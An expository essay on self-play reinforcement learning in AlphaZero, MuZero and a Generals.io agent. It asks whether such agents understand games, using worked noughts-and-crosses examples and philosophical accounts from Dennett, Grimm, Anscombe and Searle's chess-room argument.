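# Self-play reinforcement learning and whether game-trained agents understand what they are doing

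## How a program learns a game by playing itself

In self-play reinforcement learning, a computer program learns a game by playing against copies of itself, and a training procedure adjusts it according to who wins. The program begins with random moves and needs no records of human games. The method has produced programs stronger than any human player in chess, Go, shogi (Japanese chess) and some video games. The best-known come from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, had first learned to imitate the moves of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play alone. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

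Results like this lead people to use the word "understanding". The AlphaGo Zero paper describes the program as progressing towards "a sophisticated understanding of Go concepts". The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) says that AlphaGo Zero found the standard corner openings during training, much as human learners do, and that it is hard not to anthropomorphise the program at that point. Whether "understanding" is the right word depends on what the program has learned and on what its programmers built around it, and telling these apart requires going through the training in some detail.

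### The basic terms

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is simple enough to show every part of the process. A *state* is a position, meaning where the marks are and whose turn it is. An *action* is a move, which here means placing a mark in a square. The *agent* is whatever chooses the actions. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose them, which assigns a probability to each move in each position. An untrained policy might give each of the nine squares on an empty board a probability of about 1/9.

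The *reward signal* is a number that the training program computes, usually +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the average reward. This definition doesn't imply that the agent wants the reward. In board games the reward arrives only at the end, which makes learning hard because every move has to be judged by that one number. Most methods therefore also train a *value estimate*, which predicts the agent's final reward from a given position. A value of 0.9 for X means that X nearly always wins from there, and a value near 0 means that the game is usually drawn or that X wins and loses about equally often.

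In *self-play*, the agent plays against a copy of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. Each game also provides training data from both sides. If X wins, the training program labels the positions where X was to move with +1 and those where O was to move with −1.

### AlphaZero, step by step

Most later work starts from AlphaZero, a version of this method that Silver, Hubert and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). They removed the Go-specific parts of AlphaGo Zero's procedure and ran it on chess, shogi and Go. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then the computer champion, after four hours of training, and later played a 100-game match against it without a loss.

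The core of the program is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes a position as input and outputs a list of move probabilities, *p*, and a value estimate, *v*, between −1 and +1. The weights start out random, so at first both outputs are useless.

What improves them is *tree search*, the exploration of possible continuations before a move. During training AlphaZero runs 800 simulations for every move it makes. Each simulation starts from the current position and walks forward through imagined moves, taking at every step the move with the highest score on this formula:

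Q + c · P · √ΣN / (1 + N)

N is the number of times the search has tried the move, and ΣN is the total for all moves in the position. P is the network's probability for the move. Q is the average of the evaluations the search has found after playing it, so it is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. The other term is higher for moves that the network rates as likely, and it shrinks as N grows, which directs the search towards moves it has rarely tried. The factor c sets the balance between the two terms. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives the full formula for c in a successor program, where it starts at 1.25 and rises to only about 1.29 after 800 simulations.

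When a simulation reaches a position the search has not visited before, the network evaluates it once. The search then includes that value in the average for each move on the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves, and starts another simulation from the game's current position.

Take this position, with X to move:

```
 X | X | .
 O | O | .
 . | O | X
```

The top right square wins at once. The middle right square blocks O's row and leads to a draw if both sides then play correctly. The bottom left square loses, because O completes the middle row. Suppose that a network early in its training gives the winning square the lowest probability of the three. The table shows possible values after four simulations (so √ΣN is 2), with c set to 1.

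| Square | P | N | Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top right (wins) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.2 × 2/1 = 0.40 |
| Middle right (draws) | 0.5 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.5 × 2/4 = 0.35 |
| Bottom left (loses) | 0.3 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 + 0.3 × 2/2 = 0.20 |

The fifth simulation therefore tries the top right square, mostly because the search has not visited it yet. The program's rules code finds three crosses in a row and returns +1, which the search uses instead of an estimate from the network. Q for the square is now 1, and its next score is 1.22, against 0.38 and 0.24 for the others, so every later simulation chooses it too. After ten simulations, the top right square has 6 visits and the other two have 3 and 1.

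The program converts those visit counts into proportions, which form a new and better list of move probabilities, π = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). In training it draws its move from π, so it still sometimes tries an inferior move, while in a match it plays the most visited one. Suppose it plays the top right square here and X wins, so the result of the game, *z*, is +1. The program stores the position together with π and *z*.

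Training then changes the weights so as to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared term measures the error in the value estimate. The middle term is smallest when the network's probabilities p equal the search's probabilities π. The last term penalizes large weights, which keeps the network from fitting its past games too closely. Here θ stands for all the weights, and this c is a separate constant.

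Suppose the network gave the position in the example a value of 0.1. The value error is then (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, and the middle term is −(0.6 ln 0.2 + 0.3 ln 0.5 + 0.1 ln 0.3), or about 1.29. The update reduces the middle term by changing the raw score behind each move in proportion to π − p, which is +0.4 for the top right square and −0.2 for each of the others. One deliberately oversized step changes the probabilities from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) to about (0.31, 0.43, 0.26) and the value from 0.1 to 0.28. The sum of the two terms falls from 2.10 to 1.61. The lowest it can go is 0.90, because the middle term still has that value when p equals π. A real step is far smaller and averages over 4,096 positions, and AlphaZero took 700,000 steps for each game it learned.

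The program then plays its next games with the new weights. Because the network's probabilities are better, the search concentrates its simulations on better moves. Its visit counts again improve on the network's probabilities and become the next training target, without a human ever telling the program which moves are good.

The search also accounts for much of the playing strength after training. AlphaGo Zero with search reached a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point gap means that the stronger side wins about three games in four. The bare network, which played its most probable move, reached 3,055. That is close to the 3,144 of the early AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, but more than 2,000 points below the complete program. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) calls AlphaZero superhuman specifically when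 the network is paired with the search. A claim about what "AlphaZero" understands may refer to the network alone or to the network with search.

A program can learn a game without using search during training. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a Go program called QZero this way for five months on seven graphics processors, and report that it reached a level comparable to that of the original AlphaGo.

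### Where the rules are

The AlphaZero paper says that the program had no knowledge of its games "except the game rules", which is a large exception. Silver and colleagues list the ways the program uses the rules, and almost all of them are outside the network.

| Place | In noughts and crosses | In AlphaZero's chess | What the network never has to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board encoding | One grid for the marks of the player to move, one for the opponent's | 119 grids of 8 × 8, with castling rights, repetitions and a count of moves without progress | Which pieces belong to whom, and which past events still matter under the rules |
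| Legal-move filter | Sets occupied squares to probability 0 | Sets illegal moves among 4,672 candidates to 0 and rescales the rest | Which moves the rules allow |
| Simulator used by the search | Adds the mark and passes the turn | Moves the piece, removes captured ones, promotes pawns | What position a move produces |
| Final scoring | Looks for three in a row or a full board, returns +1, 0 or −1 | Detects mates and draws, and counts overlong games as draws | When a game is over and who has won it |

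The network needs to know very little about the rules, and the filter is the clearest example. A noughts-and-crosses network could put nine tenths of its raw probability on occupied squares, and the filter would still stop the program from playing on one. In the worked example, the search found the win because the scoring code detected it. The network contributed only a low rating for the winning square.

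The network still has to predict which of the allowed moves a search will favour and how the game will end. Learning to do this can teach it many of the rules indirectly. To predict results well, it has to respond differently to two crosses beside an empty square than to two crosses beside a nought, and that difference matters only because three in a row wins. The table therefore lists what the network can do without, and experiments on trained networks are needed to find out what it has learned anyway.

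Programmers can also change how much knowledge they build in and how much they leave the network to learn. The rules of Go are the same under rotation and reflection, so AlphaGo Zero's programmers trained it on eight versions of every position. AlphaZero's programmers didn't do this, because chess lacks those symmetries, so its network had to learn from its games that the corners of a Go board are equivalent. They still supplied some smaller pieces of knowledge. For example, AlphaZero adds random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search to make it explore, and scales the noise to the typical number of legal moves in the game.

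AlphaZero's generality is also a property of the training procedure. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. The chess network takes 119 input grids and the Go network takes 17, so the chess network could not process a Go position.

### MuZero: searching without the rulebook

MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, does without three of these supports. Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the simulator with a *world model*, an internal representation of how the environment changes when the agent acts, which MuZero learns along with everything else. One part of the network turns the observed board into a list of numbers, the hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a candidate move and produces the next hidden state. A third predicts move probabilities and a value from any hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does from a board. Training runs the model five moves ahead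 along games MuZero has played and adjusts the weights so that its predictions match the search probabilities and the final result.

Within its search, MuZero uses no programmed rules to determine what a move does. It filters out illegal moves only at the position where each search begins. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the network having learned to give almost no probability to moves that never occurred in its training games. The search doesn't treat finished games differently and can continue past the end of a game, where the network is supposed to keep predicting the same value.

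In the noughts and crosses example, AlphaZero's search received +1 from the scoring code at the fifth simulation. MuZero's search would instead receive the value its network predicted from the next hidden state. If that value were 0 because training had hardly begun, the top right square would score 0.22 on the following simulation and the middle right 0.38, so the search would choose the middle right even though the top right wins immediately. MuZero has to learn from the results of finished games that such a position is won.

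MuZero equalled AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, with less computation for each position in the search. In Go, it also played as well as a search using the true rules when both had ten seconds per move, although it had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second. It is less clear what its hidden states represent. Training does not require them to match the board or to allow anyone to reconstruct it, and Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent is free to "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

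The MuZero paper's abstract says that the program works without any knowledge of the game rules. That fairly describes the search after its starting position. During training, though, an ordinary program that enforced the rules ran every game. It updated the real board after each move, supplied the legal moves at the start of each search and reported the result. MuZero's inputs also reflect some knowledge of the rules. For chess, the team lengthened the board history from 8 positions to 100 so that the network could predict draws correctly, a choice that depended on knowing the drawing rules.

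### A current example: Generals.io

The simplest form of self-play now works on games much messier than chess. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained for an online strategy game in which two players spread armies over a grid and try to capture each other's base. Each player sees only the cells near their own territory, and both move at once, every half second. The agent receives a reward only at the end of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, although a self-play game lasts about 730 turns on average. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent held first place on the public ranking for ten consecutive weeks. It beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18.

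The method uses no tree search. The agent's policy chooses a move directly from its current and past observations. Training compares how a game went with the value estimate, and makes moves more probable when the game went better than estimated. In noughts and crosses, if the estimate was 0.1 and X went on to win, the difference is 0.9 in the simplest version of the calculation, and the chosen move becomes more probable. A limit keeps each change small. With the setting that Straka and colleagues used, raising a probability of 0.20 beyond 0.24 in one round does not improve the training score any further.

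The agent does not search, so it uses no simulator when it picks a move. The rules are built into the training environment, a simulator that the team checked by replaying 10,000 ranked games from the public ladder and confirming that every cell matched the game's own engine on every turn. A filter removes moves into mountains and moves from cells that the agent does not own or that hold fewer than two units. The network's input consists of 38 grids and the recent history of the opponent's totals. One grid gives the current phase of a 50-turn cycle, at the end of which all territory produces new units, and another marks the enemy general once the agent has seen it. The network therefore does not have to count turns or store the general's location itself.

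As Straka and colleagues stress, the reward contains no hand-designed knowledge of the game. The designers did, however, use their knowledge of the game in the training schedule. They knew the agent had to find the enemy general, which a random player hardly ever does at the normal distance of at least 17 steps. In the first training games they therefore placed the two generals 2 to 6 steps apart, and they increased the distance as the agent got better at beating a random opponent.

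The parts of a game are thus spread over several places, and differently in each system. AlphaZero's search applies the true rules thousands of times in a game, while its network can do without most of them. MuZero has to learn a substitute for the rules to use in its search, and the Generals.io agent uses neither when it moves. In all three systems, code that the agent did not write determines what counts as a move or a win. Judging whether such an agent understands the game therefore requires first establishing which parts of the game are in the agent and which are in the software around it.

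## What it could mean to understand a game

A chess teacher who complains that a pupil "doesn't understand the game" could mean several things: that she keeps losing, that she plays memorised moves without seeing what they do, that she doesn't know what she is supposed to achieve, or, if she is very young, that she doesn't realise this is a game. Any one of these can be true of a player or a program without the others, so each of the four abilities needs its own name.

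### Four senses of "understands"

*Skill* is the ability to produce good moves reliably, whatever process produces them. It is always limited to some range of positions and opponents. A club player who has memorised the first twelve moves of an opening plays them as well as a grandmaster would, but may make a serious mistake on the next move.

*Grasp of the domain* means representing how positions, moves and outcomes depend on one another, and using that representation. A player with this grasp sees that a knight cannot move because it shields the king from a bishop, and that it could move if the king moved aside. Someone may see such things clearly and still lose fast games to a quicker player.

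*Grasp of the task* is representing what counts as success as one aim among possible others, so that behaviour adjusts when the aim changes. A four-year-old who has learned how the pieces move may play legal chess for an hour without knowing that the point is to trap the king. She grasps part of the domain and nothing of the task. Compare a father who plays X in the noughts-and-crosses position used earlier and wants his daughter to win:

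```
 X | X | .
 O | O | .
 . | O | X
```

He takes the bottom left square because that lets her complete the middle row. If he were playing to win, he would avoid that square for the same reason.

*Knowing that one is playing* is representing the activity as a game, distinct from the world outside it. Chess players show this knowledge when they let a beginner take back a move, or abandon the game because someone in the room has fainted. It can be missing when everything else is present. Suppose a company hires a woman to choose moves on a diagram, tells her that she is routing trains, and secretly relays her choices to a chess tournament. She might choose well, work out how the parts of the diagram depend on one another, and change her choices when her employer changes the target. She would still believe that her mistakes delayed real trains. (Bernard Suits's definition of playing is stricter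 still, since it requires a player to accept the rules because they make the game possible.)

### Competence without comprehension

Daniel Dennett called skill without understanding "competence without comprehension". *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (Dennett, 2009) traced the idea to Darwin and Turing. Darwin showed that natural selection can produce well-designed organisms without understanding anything. Turing's version concerned arithmetic, which was once done by human computers who had to understand mathematics. As Dennett tells it in *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, Turing realised that their work could be reduced to mechanical steps that required no understanding. A review in Prospect of Dennett's book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* gives the example of the kingfisher, which allows for the bending of light at the water's surface when it dives but doesn't understand refraction.

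Noughts and crosses has 4,520 possible positions in which someone still has to move. A programmer could store a correct move for each of them in a table. A program that used the table would play perfectly, even though the table contains nothing about rows, threats or winning, and an opponent could not discover this by playing against it.

Dennett's phrase establishes only that competence *can* occur without comprehension, not whether a particular game program has both. In remarks that Big Think published, he also called comprehension an effect of many competences and denied that it was an independent source of them. If he was right, a program that acquired enough of the right abilities would comprehend something without needing a separate ingredient. That leaves open which abilities are the right ones.

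### Grasping what depends on what

The philosopher Grimm begins *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* with a case from Duncan Pritchard. A family comes home to find their house burned down, and the fire chief tells the young son that faulty wiring caused the fire. The boy can repeat a true explanation from a reliable source, but Pritchard denies that the boy understands why the house burned down, because he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire.

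Grimm replies that there are two ways to know a cause. The boy may just accept the chief's statement, or he may grasp how the wiring and the fire are related, and so see that there would have been no fire if the wiring had been sound. Grimm counts the second as understanding, though the fire chief has more of it. Similarly, a cook who blames an onion for his watering eyes understands why they water. A chemist understands more, because she can also predict what would happen with an onion that lacked the relevant sulphur compounds.

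On this view, understanding comes in degrees and is characterized by the ability to answer what the philosopher James Woodward called "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. A chess beginner may see that a queen sacrifice works because it leads to mate, while a master can also judge whether it would still work if one black pawn were a square further forward.

Describing how games work requires a slightly wider notion than cause. Three crosses in a row don't cause a win the way bad wiring causes a fire, because under the rules they are a win. Grimm allows for this by including other kinds of dependence. In one example he borrows, Xanthippe's widowhood depended on the death of Socrates, but the dependence isn't causal.

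Jonathan Kvanvig's account is about understanding whole subjects more than single facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* uses his term "objectual understanding" for this and distinguishes it from understanding why something is so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Kvanvig holds that understanding a subject means grasping the explanatory and conceptual connections between the pieces of information in it. A chess player could know why each of fifty moves was good and still miss what connects them, for instance that many led to the same favourable endgame.

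Kvanvig also thinks that understanding can come about by luck. He imagines a reader whose dyslexia happens to turn every falsehood in a bad history book into a truth, and holds that this reader could understand the period. Grimm and Pritchard disagree. This dispute probably doesn't matter for self-play agents, since they learn from games played under the real rules, which are a reliable source.

Neither account requires language. In later work, Grimm describes what the mind grasps as a "mobile" map, in which changing one variable changes the others that depend on it. A neural network could in principle contain such a map. Kvanvig's account is harder to apply because it concerns connections between the contents of beliefs. One would first have to show that a network has beliefs, against John Searle's argument that a program's symbols mean nothing to it.

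The table of stored moves is a good test for any account built on what-if questions. If an examiner moves a cross to another corner, the program looks up another entry and again gives the right move, as it would for any ordinary position. But it has no single representation of "two in a line with the third square empty" that contributes to the choice of move wherever the pattern occurs. It would also have no entries for a four-by-four board, where a person who understood how lines work could start working out moves. Grasp of the domain therefore depends on how an agent arrives at its moves, as well as on how good they are.

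### Whether understanding has to be put into words

Alison Hills's account is more demanding. Suppose that *p* is true because of *q*. Hills lists six things that someone who understands why *p* can do:

- follow another person's explanation of why *p*
- explain it in her own words
- conclude that *p* from the information that *q*
- draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case
- give *q* as the reason when told that *p*
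- give the right reason in a similar case

In her example, as Grimm reports it, someone accepts from a reliable authority that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer on modern farms. This person may have no answer when asked about fish, or about animals that farmers treat better.

An agent without language could do more of the things on this list than one might expect. Suppose a square wins because two crosses are already in line with it. The agent can use the two crosses to find the winning square, and can do the same when the line is a column. It cannot follow or give a spoken explanation. Giving the reason is an intermediate case. The agent cannot state why the square wins, but if it had to remove one cross to end the threat, it could choose one of the two in line with the square.

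Linda Zagzebski would not accept that as enough, because she ties understanding to the ability to articulate reasons. People who sort chicks by sex may know which are male without being able to say how they know, but she finds it much less plausible that someone could understand the American Civil War and be unable to explain it. Chess masters are an awkward case for her, because a master may find a brilliant move and say only that it "felt right". On her view, he knows that the move is good but doesn't understand why. Grimm, who thinks people can understand things they can't explain, could credit the master with understanding if his judgement changes correctly whenever the relevant features of the position change.

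Grimm seems to be right, at least about games. People can give an explanation without understanding it, as the boy might when he repeats what the fire chief told him. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift when they don't. A spoken explanation is useful evidence because it shows that the player can use a reason for something other than choosing the move, but changing the position can provide the same kind of evidence. Some philosophers add that grasping is a conscious state, in which case no behavioural test could be sufficient.

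There is also disagreement about whether these abilities differ in kind from those that ordinary knowledge involves. Sullivan argues in *Understanding* that they don't. Someone who knows that a traffic light is red would have noticed if it had been green, so ordinary knowledge also involves responding to how things might have been. If Sullivan is right, a program doesn't need a separate faculty to understand a game. The difference between a program that tracks a few features of a game and one that grasps the game may largely be how many possibilities each can respond to.

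### Knowing what one is doing

Knowing how a game works doesn't determine what a player thinks she is doing. Elizabeth Anscombe, who made this kind of self-knowledge central to the philosophy of action, wrote in *Intention* (1957) that the same action can have many descriptions, and that the agent knows it under some of them and not others. A beginner who pushes a pawn may know that she is attacking a knight but not that she is exposing her king. If her teacher asks "Why are you exposing your king?", she can reject the question because she didn't know she was doing that. Frey (2023) gives a similar example in which Smith asks Jones why he is waking up the dog. The question assumes that Jones is doing this intentionally, and he can reject it if he isn't.

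When the agent accepts the question "Why?", the answers form a chain. A chess player might say that she moved the rook to pin the queen, and that she pinned the queen to win it and eventually give checkmate. Thompson (1998), in an encyclopedia article also called *Intention*, points out that the agent's own reasoning runs in the opposite order, from the end to the means. The length of the chain indicates how much a chess player understands. The four-year-old's answers stop at how the rook moves. A player who grasps the task can continue as far as checkmate, and one who knows that she is playing can add that this is what one tries to do in chess.

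Anscombe also held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. Thompson illustrates this with a shopper who has a list and a detective who follows him, writing down what the shopper puts in his basket. If list and basket don't match, the detective changes his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. AlphaZero's value estimate resembles the detective's list, because training corrects it to fit the results of games. Its search is closer to the shopper, since it selects moves that lead to highly rated positions. But it is hard to find anything inside the network that serves as the shopping list. The best candidate is the scoring code, which is outside the network.

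Anscombe thought that animals can have intentions, although a test of answering "Why?", taken strictly, would exclude every creature without language. Her example was a cat stalking a bird. She held that animals have no distinct way of expressing their intentions (Richter, 2020, *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It*). Gustafsson (2012) explains in *Anscombe on Animal Intention* that, for her, the expression of an intention is always conventional, and the cat's movements are not.

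An observer can still describe what the cat is doing and test the description. If the cat gives up when the bird flies away, "stalking the bird" fits better than "exercising". The same method could work for a game program, though the descriptions are harder to separate. When a trained agent takes the winning square in noughts and crosses, it completes a row, wins the game and obtains a reward of +1 at once. It cannot reject any of these descriptions as the beginner rejected hers. Experimenters would need to create situations in which completing a row no longer wins, or winning no longer brings the reward, and see whether the agent's behaviour follows the row, the win or the reward.

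### What would count as evidence

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) proposed a practical definition of understanding for individual concepts within a game. A program understands a concept if it recognises it and uses its implications during play. The paper applied this definition to an AlphaZero agent for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to build a chain of pieces between two opposite sides. One Hex concept is the bridge, a pair of pieces that either of two empty cells can join. If the opponent fills one cell, the owner can still connect the pieces by filling the other.

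Lovering and colleagues explain why no single kind of evidence is enough. Good results don't show whether an agent makes its moves for the right reasons. Researchers can look inside the network with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to detect a property from the network's internal activity, but a network may encode a concept without using it. They can also set up positions that the agent wins only if it plays the move the concept calls for. Failing such a test is more informative than passing it, because an agent that passes might be following a cruder rule. Lovering and colleagues admit that "block the chain that is about to win" would describe all the concepts they tested this way.

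An *intervention* can connect the two kinds of evidence. Researchers change the network's internal activity, for example so that it represents a bridge as absent, and check whether the agent's moves change as predicted. The table extends these standards to all four senses.

| Sense | Evidence for | Evidence against | Not enough alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Good moves throughout the claimed range, including against opponents who look for weaknesses | Repeated blunders within that range | A high average score against similar opponents |
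| Grasp of the domain | Representations of how the game works that change the agent's moves when researchers alter them, and sound play in unfamiliar positions | Success only near positions from training, or representations with no effect on play | Winning, or a successful probe |
| Grasp of the task | The agent receives a new aim and uses what it has already learned to pursue it | It pursues the old aim despite clear information about the new one | Learning the new aim through full retraining |
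| Knowing that one is playing | The agent distinguishes moves in a game from the same moves with consequences outside it, and acts accordingly | It treats the two alike although it has the information to tell them apart | Following the rules, or producing the word "game" |

The entry on retraining matters because self-play would work just as well with the rewards reversed. Successfully retraining a network from random weights to lose at chess shows that the training method is general, but not that the earlier network represented winning as one aim among several.

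Negative results also need careful interpretation. AlphaZero's network receives no input indicating what the players are trying to achieve. If the network keeps playing to win after its programmers decide that the goal is to lose, it never received an instruction that it could have ignored. A fair test of whether an agent understands its task must give it some way to detect that the task has changed.

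## Whether a game program's symbols mean anything to it

In a noughts-and-crosses program, a one in the network's first input grid stands for a mark made by the player to move. The American philosopher John Searle argued that such symbols mean something to the people who use the program but nothing to the program. If he was right, a program could not understand the game however well it played, because nothing in the program would be about positions or moves.

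### The chess room

Searle is best known for the Chinese room, a thought experiment he published in 1980. In 1999 he gave a chess version of it in The New York Review of Books, while reviewing a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Two years earlier IBM's computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and Kurzweil had suggested that the machine was thinking.

Searle imagines a man who can't play chess, locked in a room. People outside pass him symbols that represent positions on a chessboard, though he doesn't know this. He looks the symbols up in a book and passes back the ones listed for them. If the book is good enough, he wins, and the people outside think he plays well, although he doesn't understand chess at all. Searle concludes that if the man doesn't come to understand chess by running the program in the book, a computer doesn't come to understand it that way either.

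The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* traces the idea behind the Chinese room back to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1948 about a chess program that a person could carry out by following written instructions. The person would not even need to know that the symbols recorded a game.

Searle's *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990) sets out the argument's premises. Applied to chess, they are:

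1. A chess program is purely formal. Its instructions identify symbols by their shape, whatever the symbols stand for.
2. Understanding chess requires thoughts that are about something. A player who worries about her queen is thinking about the queen.
3. Manipulating symbols by their shape is not enough to produce thoughts about anything.

Searle argued that a machine cannot understand something solely because it runs the right program, so running a chess program is not enough for understanding chess. He still thought that brains are machines that think, and he left open whether someone could build a thinking machine out of other materials.

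The first premise is true of a program printed on paper, but a running program is a physical process in which some states cause others. The philosopher David Chalmers parodied the argument with a recipe. In his version, recipes are purely formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. Searle replied that such objections appeal to the physics of the hardware, which his opponents consider irrelevant. This reply seems too hasty, because a program determines which of the machine's states cause which others, and the same pattern of causes can occur in different hardware. The third premise depends on whether such a pattern could give the symbols a meaning.

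### The man and the rest of the room

Kurzweil replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that the man is only the central processor, a small part of a larger system. He argued that he understood English although none of his neurons did, and that the understanding would likewise belong to the whole pattern of the program and the notes. Philosophers call this the systems reply. The roboticist Hans Moravec also made it in his *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*. He estimated that a person working by hand would need perhaps 50,000 years for each second of intelligent conversation, and he located the understanding in the changing pattern of symbols on the paper.

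Searle had already answered that the man could memorise the book and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought this version supported the other side. In his draft *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1989), he pointed out that computers constantly run programs that interpret other programs. He called the man's ordinary personality Man1 and the personality produced by the rules Man2, and said that only Man2 knows Chinese. He restated the objection in *Notes for Chinese Room symposium* (1990), accusing Searle of confusing the mental qualities of one process with those of another that the first is carrying out.

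To test this objection, suppose the man in the chess room wants to lose. He still wins if he follows the book, and if he departs from it he can't choose a bad move on purpose, because he doesn't know which symbols stand for bad moves. His knowledge and wishes don't affect which moves are selected, so his ignorance is poor evidence about whatever does select them.

However, McCarthy's objection doesn't establish that there is a Man2 in the chess room. The philosopher David Cole observed that visitors to the Chinese room could ask what it had for breakfast, and that the answers wouldn't be the man's. Those answers would be some evidence of a second person, but the chess room can't provide evidence of this kind because it produces only moves.

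Searle told Kurzweil that neither the man nor the whole room has any way to get from the symbols to their meanings. The disagreement therefore depends on whether anything in a running program determines what its symbols mean.

### One program, two games

Searle's 1990 article gives a reason to think that a game program's symbols mean nothing to it. In his Chinese room thought experiment, the man in the room gets bored and decides to treat the Chinese symbols as moves in a chess game. Someone looking in through the window treats them as predictions about the stock market. Searle asks which meaning the system is "giving off now", and answers that the symbols have no meaning of their own, because people could interpret them in an unlimited number of ways.

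The philosopher Jerry Fodor had used a similar case in *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother* (1978). According to Rapaport's *On the Relation of Computing to the World* (2015), Fodor took up a suggestion by Georges Rey and imagined two computers, one simulating the Six Day War and the other a game of chess, that go through exactly the same internal steps. Fodor's main target, according to Dennett's *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (1991), was procedural semantics, which explains a symbol's meaning by the procedures a machine carries out with it. If the same procedures can simulate both a war and a chess game, they can't determine which of the two the symbols are about.

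A real war would hardly match a chess game step for step. But there is a small game that matches noughts and crosses exactly. Two players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, and each number can be taken only once. The first player to hold three numbers that sum to 15 wins. The connection is a magic square:

```
 8 | 1 | 6
 3 | 5 | 7
 4 | 9 | 2
```

Every row, column and diagonal sums to 15, and no other set of three different numbers from 1 to 9 does. Taking a number is therefore equivalent to marking its square, and holding three numbers that sum to 15 is equivalent to completing a line.

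Here again is the position from the earlier sections, with X to move:

```
 X | X | .
 O | O | .
 . | O | X
```

Suppose the network has nine input slots for each player and nine outputs, numbered from left to right and top to bottom. The table gives both readings of the same numbers.

| In the network | In noughts and crosses | In the number game |
|---|---|---|
| First grid has ones in slots 1, 2 and 9 | X has the top left, top middle and bottom right | The player to move holds 8, 1 and 2 |
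| Second grid has ones in slots 4, 5 and 8 | O has the middle left, centre and bottom middle | The opponent holds 3, 5 and 9 |
| Output 3 | Top right completes the top row and wins | 6 wins, because 8 + 1 + 6 = 15 |
| Output 6 | Middle right blocks O's row | 7 stops the opponent from making 3 + 5 + 7 |
| Output 7 | Bottom left lets O complete the row | 4 lets the opponent take 7 and win |

To switch games, a programmer changes only the code that connects the network to the players, leaving the network's weights as they were. A one in slot 1 used to mean that a player had marked the top left square, and now means that the player has taken the number 8. If the program played noughts and crosses perfectly before, it now plays the number game perfectly.

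Training doesn't distinguish the two games either. Suppose a programmer starts two training runs with the same random weights and the same sequence of random choices. In one run the scoring code checks for three in a line, and in the other it adds up numbers. Both give +1 in the same cases, so the two agents play the same games, receive the same corrections and end up with identical networks.

Nothing inside the network, then, determines which of the two games it is playing. For a person there usually is an answer, and changing the game is one way to find it. Someone who adds numbers can adjust if the target becomes 16, and someone who looks for lines can adjust if the board grows to four by four. The network can't be tested in either way because it has no input for the target or the size of the board. If its designers had given it the numbers as quantities, along with the target, it might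 have learned to add, and "the number game" would then describe how it worked as well as how people used it.

### How many readings are possible

The example doesn't support Searle's claim that there is no limit to the readings. McCarthy thought cryptography showed why this claim was false. If Searle were right, coded messages would often have several solutions, but a simple substitution cipher in English generally has only one once the message is longer than about 20 letters. Suppose someone reads the Chinese character for "dog" as "IBM" to turn a conversation into a market forecast. The character must also mean IBM the next time it appears, and the reading soon stops making sense. Preserving it would require a list of special rules that kept growing as the conversation went on. McCarthy challenged Searle to take a page of dialogue from a Chinese novel and invent a language in which it was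 a stock-market prediction.

There are 362,880 ways to assign the numbers from 1 to 9 to the nine squares, and only eight of them, the magic square and its rotations and reflections, make every line sum to 15. Suppose the programmer instead numbers the squares in reading order. In the position above, X then holds 1, 2 and 9, and O holds 4, 5 and 8. The program takes 3 to complete its top row, but no three of its numbers sum to 15, and O takes 6 and wins with 4 + 5 + 6.

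McCarthy is therefore right that most readings fail. But for formal games, he was wrong to think it very unlikely that two substantially different readings would both fit a large and varied body of behaviour. The same nine-entry key to the number game works however many games the program plays. This is possible because two formal games can have exactly the same structure, whereas a second reading of a conversation would also have to fit the many things outside the conversation that it refers to.

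Chalmers and other critics of Searle also require a correct description of a program to cover what it would have done with other inputs, not just what it did. This rules out Searle's later suggestion that the molecules in a wall could count as running a program, because nobody can say what the wall would have computed with different input. The number game meets this requirement too, because its two readings agree on every possible position.

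### Connecting the program to the world

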